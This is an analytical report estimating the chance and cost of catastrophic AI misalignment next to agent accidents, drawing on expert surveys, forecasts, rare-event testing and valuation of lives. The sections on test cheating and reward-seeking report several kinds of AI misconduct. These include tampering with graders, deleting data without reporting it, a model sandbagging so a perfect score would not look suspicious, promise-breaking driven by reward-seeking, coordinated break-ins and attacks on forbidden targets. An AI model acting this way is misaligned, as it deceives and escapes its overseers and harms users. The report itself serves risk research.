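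The argument against estimating catastrophic losses from small ones is that the two may not be contained in the same way. People usually notice an accident and contain it. During the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, companies that heard about other victims switched off their own computers, which Henderson and colleagues give as an example of feedback that limits losses. An agent that makes a mistake has no reason to resist containment, but a competent misaligned agent might hide what it was doing, wait until it had more access, or prevent operators from shutting it down. Its worst act would then not be drawn from the same distribution as its ordinary mistakes, and years of data on small losses could be little help in predicting it.

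The curve could also stop holding after a change in capability. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyses systems in which small random changes near a threshold cause a sudden jump to a much worse state. Such jumps can themselves produce heavy-tailed losses, so a heavy tail doesn't rule out a sudden break. But losses from before the threshold may not show where it lies or how bad losses would be beyond it. If agents can't yet take over a power grid, for example, their accident record contains no information about how often they would succeed once they could.

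*Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a related gap in the standard insurance model, which treats catastrophes as random events, each with a loss drawn from a known distribution. Even the simplest version requires an analyst to specify that distribution, but there are no past losses from a misalignment catastrophe to fit it to. The analyst therefore has to build it from scenarios and state the assumptions behind them.

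The objections are much weaker for catastrophic errors. If a defect in a widely used model makes thousands of agents fail on the same day, the process resembles the one behind smaller shared failures, and people would try to contain it in similar ways. An analyst can reasonably use a fitted tail for that cell of the original table, with a wide range for α and an explicit cap. For catastrophic misalignment, the accident curve is at most weak evidence. A low estimate from that curve shouldn't reassure anyone, because better backups could remove most accident losses without changing what a misaligned agent would try to do.

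## Estimating the chance of catastrophe from arguments and expert judgement

There are no past misalignment catastrophes to count, and the accident curve is little help in predicting future ones, so estimates have to rely on arguments and opinions. An analyst can break a catastrophe scenario into steps and give each step a probability, or ask experts and forecasters for a probability directly. Published estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because the questions differed.

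### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known step-by-step estimate comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal might try to take power from people. Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have come true. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the same six steps to criticise them.

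| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Product if this step is 10 points lower | Product if this step is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
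| 4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Changing one step by 10 points makes little difference. Lowering all six by 10 points gives 1.6%, though, and raising them all gives 12.7%. Few people could defend 40% rather than 50% for something like step 3, so the product is uncertain by a factor of several even for someone who accepts every step.

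Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. If an analyst now treats the first two steps as certain because companies are racing to build agents, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the result is 9.9%.

Full disempowerment is also a much stricter test than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith counted power-seeking as high-impact in step 4 if it caused more than $1 trillion of damage in total. The more relevant figure here is therefore 13.5%, the product of the first four steps.

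### Objections to multiplying the steps

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the steps before it, and people find it hard to estimate them that way. Suppose an analyst is unsure which of two views of AI is right. Under the first, each of six steps has a 90% chance, so catastrophe is 53% likely. Under the second, each step has a 30% chance, so catastrophe is 0.07% likely. If the two views are equally plausible, the right answer is the average of the two results, about 27%. An analyst who instead averages the views at each step gets 60% for every step and only 4.7% for catastrophe.

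The remedy is to estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps came true. If the first step comes true, the alarming view becomes more plausible, so the probability of the second step should rise from 60% to 75%. Carlsmith presents his probabilities as conditional, but nobody can easily check whether he updated enough between steps.

Critics also complain that a long enough list of required steps makes any outcome look improbable, an error sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and people are reluctant to give a step 99% even when they should. The same method can also make disaster look likely. Someone could list six things that must go right for humanity to stay safe, give each 80%, and conclude that disaster has a 74% chance.

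A third complaint is that the list leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Misaligned agents could do enormous damage even if alignment isn't especially difficult, for example if a company skipped precautions it knew how to take. Any omitted route adds to the total risk, so multiplying probabilities in this way gives something closer to an estimate for one scenario than for all misalignment.

These are good reasons not to put much trust in the 5%, but estimating each step is still useful. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30% have little to discuss until they know which step they disagree on. It is also sensible to compare the product of the step probabilities with a direct guess at the overall chance and, if the two differ widely, to look for the step responsible.

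### Would a wrong aim lead to disaster?

Disagreements about steps 3 and 4 are the most useful, because those steps contain the theory of misalignment. Thorstad argues that the usual defence of them conflates several claims. Power would help agents achieve many different goals, but it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, since other goals may hold them back. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it. The argument also requires agents to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and an agent that pursues some power might not go that far.

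Misalignment can also be harmless, as it would be in a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care so little about disempowering people, or so much about something else, that it was willing to disempower them. Thorstad thinks the standard examples of misalignment fall far short of that. In one, a system rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys hoarded the keys. These systems were very simple, but Thorstad expects models trained on a large part of human knowledge to understand what people want from them. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sound moral reasons.

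That last piece of evidence is weak because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently when working towards a goal. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. But the break-in was far less extreme than seeking control over humanity, so Thorstad's point about degree still holds.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a far more worrying conclusion with a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that score an agent only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Human preferences are too complex to write down in full, so the agent works from an approximation. A designer who sends *k* bits can convey at most *k* bits about those preferences. Most possible states of the world are worth little to people, and a very capable agent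 will find whichever state scores highest on the approximation. Under the paper's conditions, that state is catastrophic for virtually any fixed objective of this kind unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on outages and simulated tests. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single code change accepted, so it would have to be very competent to do great harm. Similarly, an untrained robot will probably just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. In these examples, greater competence makes catastrophe more likely, whereas accidents should become rarer as agents get better at their work. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities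 by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

The theorem is useful because it states its assumptions exactly, but it doesn't give the probability that they hold. It assumes an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that today's industrial training methods produce. However, a trained model may not maximise the objective used to train it, and developers can change an objective after seeing bad results, if the early ones are survivable.

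*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, separates catastrophes from lesser harm by comparing an agent's results with two reference points. The baseline is how things would go without the agent. The "orthogonal" value is what people would get from a world whose course had nothing to do with their preferences, as if all the benefits of past human effort had gone. Suppose the baseline is worth 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might leave the world at 99.99, which is harmful but trivial, while an agent that leaves it at 40 has undone most of what people had built. By this standard, a loss of $100 billion would barely lower the value, since it is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

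Neither side offers numbers for Carlsmith's table, but their dispute could change its result substantially. An analyst persuaded by Thorstad might put steps 3 and 4 at 10% each, which would reduce the product from 5% to 0.2%. One who expects the theorem's conditions to hold might put both at 95%, which would raise it to 18%.

### The Delphi study

The alternative is to ask many people. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds, seeing members' anonymous answers and reasons between them. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

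MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked the experts how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm over the next five years. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of the severity scale described earlier. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, and if several kinds were possible, the experts were to use the most severe. An expert could therefore assign points to "catastrophic" without expecting any deaths.

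The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the panel put the chance of misalignment causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at about 17% in the first scenario and 9% in the second. If the risk is the same every year, those figures are equivalent to about 3.7% and 1.9% a year. The definition of "pragmatic" was deliberately vague, so the drop of 8 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

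"Dangerous capabilities" was rated higher than misalignment, at 21.5%, falling to 12%. That category includes harm from misaligned systems, misuse and malfunction. An analyst can't add its figure to the one for misalignment, because one event could belong to both categories.

Agent accidents fit best in a third category, "lack of capability or robustness". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it as AI that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the panel still put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, and above 10% for only five, which did not include this one. Its estimate for catastrophic unreliability was therefore between 5% and 10%, close to the 9% for misalignment. This is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' view that mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe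 harm.

### How much weight can the 17% bear?

The figure is an average, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes. If 80 out of 100 experts said 2% and the other 20 said 77%, the median would be 2% but the average would be 17%, which is far from every expert's estimate.

The format may also have pushed the numbers up. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The lowest-rated risks give some reason to suspect this. Even exposure to toxic content and a lack of transparency in AI systems, two of the 24 categories, got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years after mitigation. One expert said lack of transparency wasn't a meaningful risk to society in itself, but still gave it a low, nonzero chance of harm.

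Taken together, the estimates look high. Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the risks and at least 5% for the other six. Adding these averages gives an expected number of at least two risks, out of 24, that cause a catastrophe by late 2030. This is less extreme than it sounds, because one disaster could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that they did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and that the risks are probably correlated.

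The estimates also depend on who is on the panel. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly, of whom 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer a long survey about them. Each expert rated only their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest. But specialists may know something that outsiders don't, and an analyst can't remove the bias without discarding some of that knowledge.

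### When ordinary failures add up to a catastrophe

The question covered total harm from a risk over five years, whether or not it came from a single event. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by the end of that period. At least one expert seems to have thought in yearly totals, commenting that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discrimination by AI systems under $20 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks were already doing more damage than that every year.

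Agent accidents could reach the threshold for a catastrophe in the same way. The illustrative total of $1.2 billion a year comes to $6 billion over five years, but the heavy-tailed total of about $17 billion a year comes to about $85 billion. With slightly more agent use, the combined losses from many deleted databases and wrong refunds would qualify as a catastrophe, although no one would experience them as one.

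The experts also drew the line between error and misalignment loosely. One argued that a coding agent that drops a table from a live database is an AI pursuing its own goal against a human one. The expert thought this might cost a small company thousands of dollars, but that the same act on a national database of air passengers would cause mayhem. Another expected many narrow systems to cause many smaller misalignments, rather than one superintelligence to cause a disaster.

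Some of the 17% may therefore reflect losses already included in the accident total, and an analyst who used the figure unadjusted would count those losses twice. A better question would be how likely it is that a single misaligned system, or several acting together, causes more than $100 billion of harm in one connected event.

It is also unclear whether the experts were estimating gross or net harm. One of them asked whether to count all the harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. The expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that is less accurate for some patients. The estimate may lead to deaths by delaying those patients' transplants, but the alternative could be an expensive test that they would never receive. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities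 would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they would change little, some of the experts were describing dangers that would exist without AI.

### Forecasting tournaments and surveys

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, roughly 50 to 1,700 times lower than 17%. The main source is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) debated and revised their estimates. In that tournament, a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths.

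Much of the gap could come from that definition. If the death tolls of AI catastrophes followed a Pareto tail with an index of 0.7, like some of the cyber losses discussed earlier, events with at least 800 million deaths would be about 108 times rarer than events with at least 1 million. A 17% chance of the smaller threshold being reached would then imply a 0.16% chance for the larger one, which is within the tournament's range. This is only a rough check, since a tail taken from insurance data may not apply to AI catastrophes. If a misaligned AI either fails early or takes over completely, few outcomes would fall between the two thresholds, and the definition would explain much less of the gap.

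| Estimate | What counts | Period | Probability | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or similar intangible harm | 2025–2030 | 17% | 3.7% |
| Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic mitigations | The same | 2025–2030 | 9% | 1.9% |
| Carlsmith, first four steps | Over $1 trillion of damage | 2021–2070 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
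| Carlsmith, all six steps | Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 2021–2070 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Forecasting tournaments | Around 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% | 0.001% to 0.04% |

The last column assumes the risk is the same every year. This is a poor assumption for Carlsmith's estimate in particular, because the most dangerous systems in his argument did not exist in 2021.

Differing definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, because people who answer the same question also disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The groups read each other's arguments and had incentives to persuade each other, but most of the gap remained. Some of it probably comes from their different starting points. Superforecasters tend to start with how often anything has killed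 a large part of humanity, which is almost never, and then adjust, whereas AI experts are more likely to start with how the technology works and ask what would prevent a catastrophe.

Surveys of AI researchers give figures closer to the specialists'. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first. Although the two medians came from different people, the result suggests that many respondents chose a round number that sounded suitably small or worrying.

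### What track record do forecasters have?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so the nearest substitute is the track record of forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters have tended to expect slower progress than actually occurred. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

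This is a reason to distrust very low estimates that depend on slow progress, but it is much weaker evidence about harm. Someone can underestimate how quickly agents will improve and still be right that people will notice and contain the dangerous ones. Forecasters who are accurate on ordinary questions may also be less reliable on events with a probability of 1 in 1,000, because checking such a forecast would take thousands of similar cases.

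Saeri and colleagues note that their panel's estimates agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This agreement is modest support for the estimates, since 1.7% would also be within an order of magnitude of 17%, and the question sets a much lower threshold for deaths.

For now, an analyst should run the comparison with several probabilities and state the definition that goes with each. Waiting for events to show which estimate is right would take a long time. Suppose someone in 2025 was evenly split between a 17% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.35% chance. After five years without a catastrophe, that person should still give the higher estimate a 45% chance of being right.

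## Using tests of current agents to narrow the estimate

Tests can provide evidence much sooner than real disasters would. A developer or an outside tester can run an agent thousands of times in simulation and count how often it misbehaves. This works well for behaviour that appears once in a hundred runs. But if agents carry out billions of tasks a year, behaviour too rare to appear in a test could still do enormous damage.

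### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times and sees no failures. If the chance of failure in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that

p < 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can exclude a failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence. After 3,000 runs with no failures, the tester can exclude a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence.

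Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, which would cost $300 million at an assumed 10 cents per run. At a failure rate of one in a billion, agents that carry out 10 billion runs a year would still fail ten times a year. That would be a trivial loss of $20,000 a year if each failure cost $2,000, but it would mean ten catastrophes a year if each failure were a misalignment catastrophe. To show that agents would cause fewer than one catastrophe per thousand years, the tester would have to rule out a rate above one in 10 trillion. That takes 30 trillion runs without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of use at the assumed volume.

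The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit. An agent that fails on average once in a billion runs has a 37% chance of completing a billion test runs without a failure, so a clean record of that length does little to distinguish it from an agent that never fails.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Engineers and financial analysts have long used a method called importance sampling to estimate rare events without waiting for them. Applied to a language model, it has four steps:

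1. Alter a copy of the model so that it fails much more often.
2. Run the copy many times and record the failures.
3. Give each failure a weight, which is the probability that the original model would produce exactly that output divided by the probability that the copy would.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

Suppose the original fails once in a million runs and the copy fails once in ten. Suppose also that the copy makes every route to failure more likely by the same factor. Each of the copy's failures then has a weight of 1/100,000. A thousand runs of the copy produce about 100 failures, whose weights add up to 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the original's failure rate of one in a million. Running the original itself would take about 100 million runs to produce as many failures and reach similar precision.

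In practice, the copy will take some routes to failure more often than others. If 99% of the original's failures come through a route that the copy almost never takes, a typical estimate will be about 100 times too low, and the sample will contain no sign of the error.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to build the altered copy for language models. The method estimates how often a model will produce a specified kind of output from one fixed prompt, given the randomness in how it chooses words. It needs no examples of the failure. It trains the copy to raise a separate score, such as the probability of a key word, and penalises it for drifting too far from the original. The penalty increases automatically if the weights become too uneven.

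Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word, such as "Sorceress" in a continuation of "Once upon a time". Others required three words, or text that a profanity filter would flag. These events are little like disasters, but the researchers could check most of the results separately, using the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word.

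The method worked well for single words. For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability when the method used about 1,100 samples of 50-token text. Direct counting would have needed about 92 million samples. Even including the compute used to train the copy, the method took about 950 times less compute than direct counting. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of about 15.

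The advantage shrank as the events became more complicated. When three words had to appear in any order, direct counting took only 11 times as much compute as the method for the rarest event, and less compute than the method for the more common ones. Errors were also generally larger on Gemma-2.

Published estimates of catastrophic risk differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so an estimate within a factor of ten would be a great improvement. But Yang and colleagues haven't tested the method on real agent failures, because nobody has reliable true probabilities to compare the estimates with. A tester also has to specify the failure in advance and choose a score that covers every important way it could happen. For example, a score based on the standard delete command could miss an agent that destroys files by overwriting them.

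The fixed prompt is a more serious limit for misalignment. An agent with a hidden aim might behave well on every prompt a tester tries, with almost no variation between samples, and then act on its aim when it sees an opening. Sampling more outputs from the tested prompts would not reveal that aim.

### How often agents cheat in tests

Small misaligned acts are common enough to count directly. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

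*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the leaders is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also averaged 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

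Other tests give very different figures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of all attempts and 3.4% of successful ones. The audits used different models and detection methods, so the figures don't establish a hundredfold rise in cheating, but they do show that no model has a single cheating rate that an analyst could put into a formula.

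Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and listed forbidden actions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

Most of these rates are probably too low for the conditions tested, because detection methods can miss cases. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses an AI monitor to search agents' reasoning and actions for cheating, treats its results as lower bounds.

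### How training can produce cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automated program, scores the agent's work and training reinforces whatever scores well. An agent can learn to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers intended. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

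*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what models believed. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

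| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on its estimate of the grader's preferences. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

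These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so 87% is not an estimate for the model OpenAI released. The experiment is still good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, because it compares versions of one model from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. They worry most about settings where the grader is absent or flawed, and warn that in the extreme a model might try to seize control of the reward process.

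### From a cheating rate to a chance of catastrophe

If agents cheated in 0.8% of 10 billion tasks a year, they would cheat 80 million times. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from that figure requires knowing what share of such acts lead to one. If the share is one in a billion, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.08 a year. If it is one in a million billion, the expected number is about one every 12.5 million years. Nobody has measured the share, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess at that share.

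Like the accident rates from tests with built-in traps, the 0.8% may not apply to ordinary use. Real tasks can also give agents access to money or infrastructure that no test includes.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues show that GPT-5.5, when choosing between code the grader would prefer and code the user would prefer, treated the choice as a test and submitted the user's preference. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If models hide their behaviour like this, training against the cheating that testers catch could lower the measured rate of cheating without removing the aim behind it.

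Agents' misaligned choices aren't independent of one another either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents also coordinated in the break-in at Hugging Face. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

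A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for agents that work together. The rule of three is also less reliable when runs depend on each other. If 1,000 agents copy whatever the first one does, 1,000 clean runs may provide little more evidence than one.

The next model may behave differently. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that, in simulations with its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Less than two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a very low cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The two results cover different versions and different behaviour, so neither offsets the other. AISI also warns that harm could increase with capability even if the cheating rate stays constant, according to The Decoder's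 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Some evidence suggests that small acts lead to larger ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model to cheat on tasks with minor harms made it cheat much more on serious ones. Faisal describes a similar result in Anthropic research from August 2026, where models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment. But an agent can cheat on a test without wanting anything beyond a good score. Taking over a power grid would usually require an aim that extends past the task and the ability to carry out a long plan while people try to stop it. The experiments make it more likely that minor cheating and serious misalignment are related, but they can't show how often one would develop into the other.

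### What the tests can rule out

Tests of what an agent can do are more useful here than tests of what it tends to do, because they can help bound a very small risk without billions of runs. Suppose testers instruct an agent to take over a realistic simulation of a power grid, give it plenty of help, and see it fail in all 300 attempts. By the rule of three, its success rate under those conditions is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If it fails because it lacks a necessary skill, the chance that it would succeed without being asked is presumably far lower. This conclusion holds only if the agent was really trying, and it doesn't apply to more capable models.

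METR's records support the same conclusion. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR judges that agents are well short of being able to run a rogue deployment (copies operating outside their developers' control) that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. The list would omit any incident that an agent had concealed completely, but this is still decent evidence against an imminent takeover by agents like those METR observed. It is much weaker evidence against a $100 billion loss, which an agent might cause before anyone shut it down.

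Tests of behaviour can still change an estimate, and a failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model passes it 80% of the time because it often recognises that it is being tested. Someone who initially puts the chance of misalignment at 50% should lower that estimate only to 46% after a pass, but raise it to 80% after a failure. Repeating the test may add little, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

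An analyst can update Carlsmith's estimate in the same way. The reward-seeking results bear most directly on his third step, that aligned agents are difficult to build, which he gave a 40% probability. If the results are twice as likely when the step is true as when it is false, its probability rises to 57%, and the probability of all six steps rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If the results are only 1.2 times as likely, the probability of all six rises to 5.7%.

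## Valuing a catastrophe and comparing the totals

The expected harm from a catastrophe also depends on the size of the loss. Much of that loss could be deaths, so comparing it with accidents in dollar terms requires putting a dollar value on a life. The result can change more than a hundredfold depending on whether the analyst assumes a catastrophe that destroys money or one that kills people.

### How governments value a life

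Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that government agencies look at what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, often 1 in 10,000, rather than what they would pay to avoid certain death. Some researchers ask people directly, while others infer the answer from behaviour, such as the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life.

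The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean air rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency said its old method conveyed more certainty than was warranted. The uncertainty is real, but anyone who chooses between preventing deaths and preventing financial losses still implies a value, even without stating one.

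### Why the value suits small risks better than mass death

People can pay in proportion to the risk they want to avoid only when that risk is small. At $14.2 million per life, avoiding a 5% chance of death would be worth $710,000 to each person, which is more than most people could raise.

A catastrophe with 1 million deaths is less of a problem in this respect than it sounds, because in a world of 8 billion people it would kill 1 person in 8,000, which is close to an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. But the standard value leaves out the effects of so many people dying together, such as the collapse of a health service or a government.

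Applying the method to extinction is a much bigger stretch. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that using the standard value this way assumes the cost of losing everyone equals the sum of the costs of losing each person. That sum leaves out the end of human history and the people who would otherwise have been born.

Income also affects the value, because richer people can pay more for safety. Chevalier notes that estimates for Europe are about half those for the United States, in line with GDP per person. At half the US figure, 1 million deaths would cost $7.1 trillion instead of $14.2 trillion. Local values for a much poorer country would lower the total further, even though the loss would be just as great. The calculations below avoid this by using the US figure for everyone, but few countries could afford to spend on safety at that rate.

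Discounting matters little to the comparison over a few years, because it shrinks accident losses and catastrophic losses by similar amounts. At the 3% and 7% annual rates that US agencies have used, preventing a death five years from now counts for 86% or 71% as much as preventing one today. Over a century, however, a 3% rate reduces a loss to about 5% of its size and a 7% rate to about 0.1%, so losses in the distant future count for very little.

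Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, think this misses most of what extinction would destroy. Shulman and Thornley reply that governments can't base policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. That premise would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley suggest counting what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

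Even that willingness may depend on how the question is asked. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

### The yearly comparison

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 17% chance of catastrophic misalignment over five years. The least costly purely financial event that qualifies does just over $100 billion of damage. Its expected harm is

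0.17 × $100 billion / 5 = $3.4 billion a year

An event that kills just over 1 million people also qualifies. With the same probability, its expected harm is

0.17 × 1 million × $14.2 million / 5 ≈ $483 billion a year

The second figure is 142 times the first, though both describe a loss at the edge of the same category. Larger events would increase either figure. Dividing 17% by five gives an average of 3.4% a year. This is slightly less than the 3.7% given earlier, which is the chance of a catastrophe in any year that begins without one having happened.

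Suppose that the net accident cost is $50 billion a year. The chance of catastrophe that would match it is

break-even chance per year = net accident cost / loss in a catastrophe

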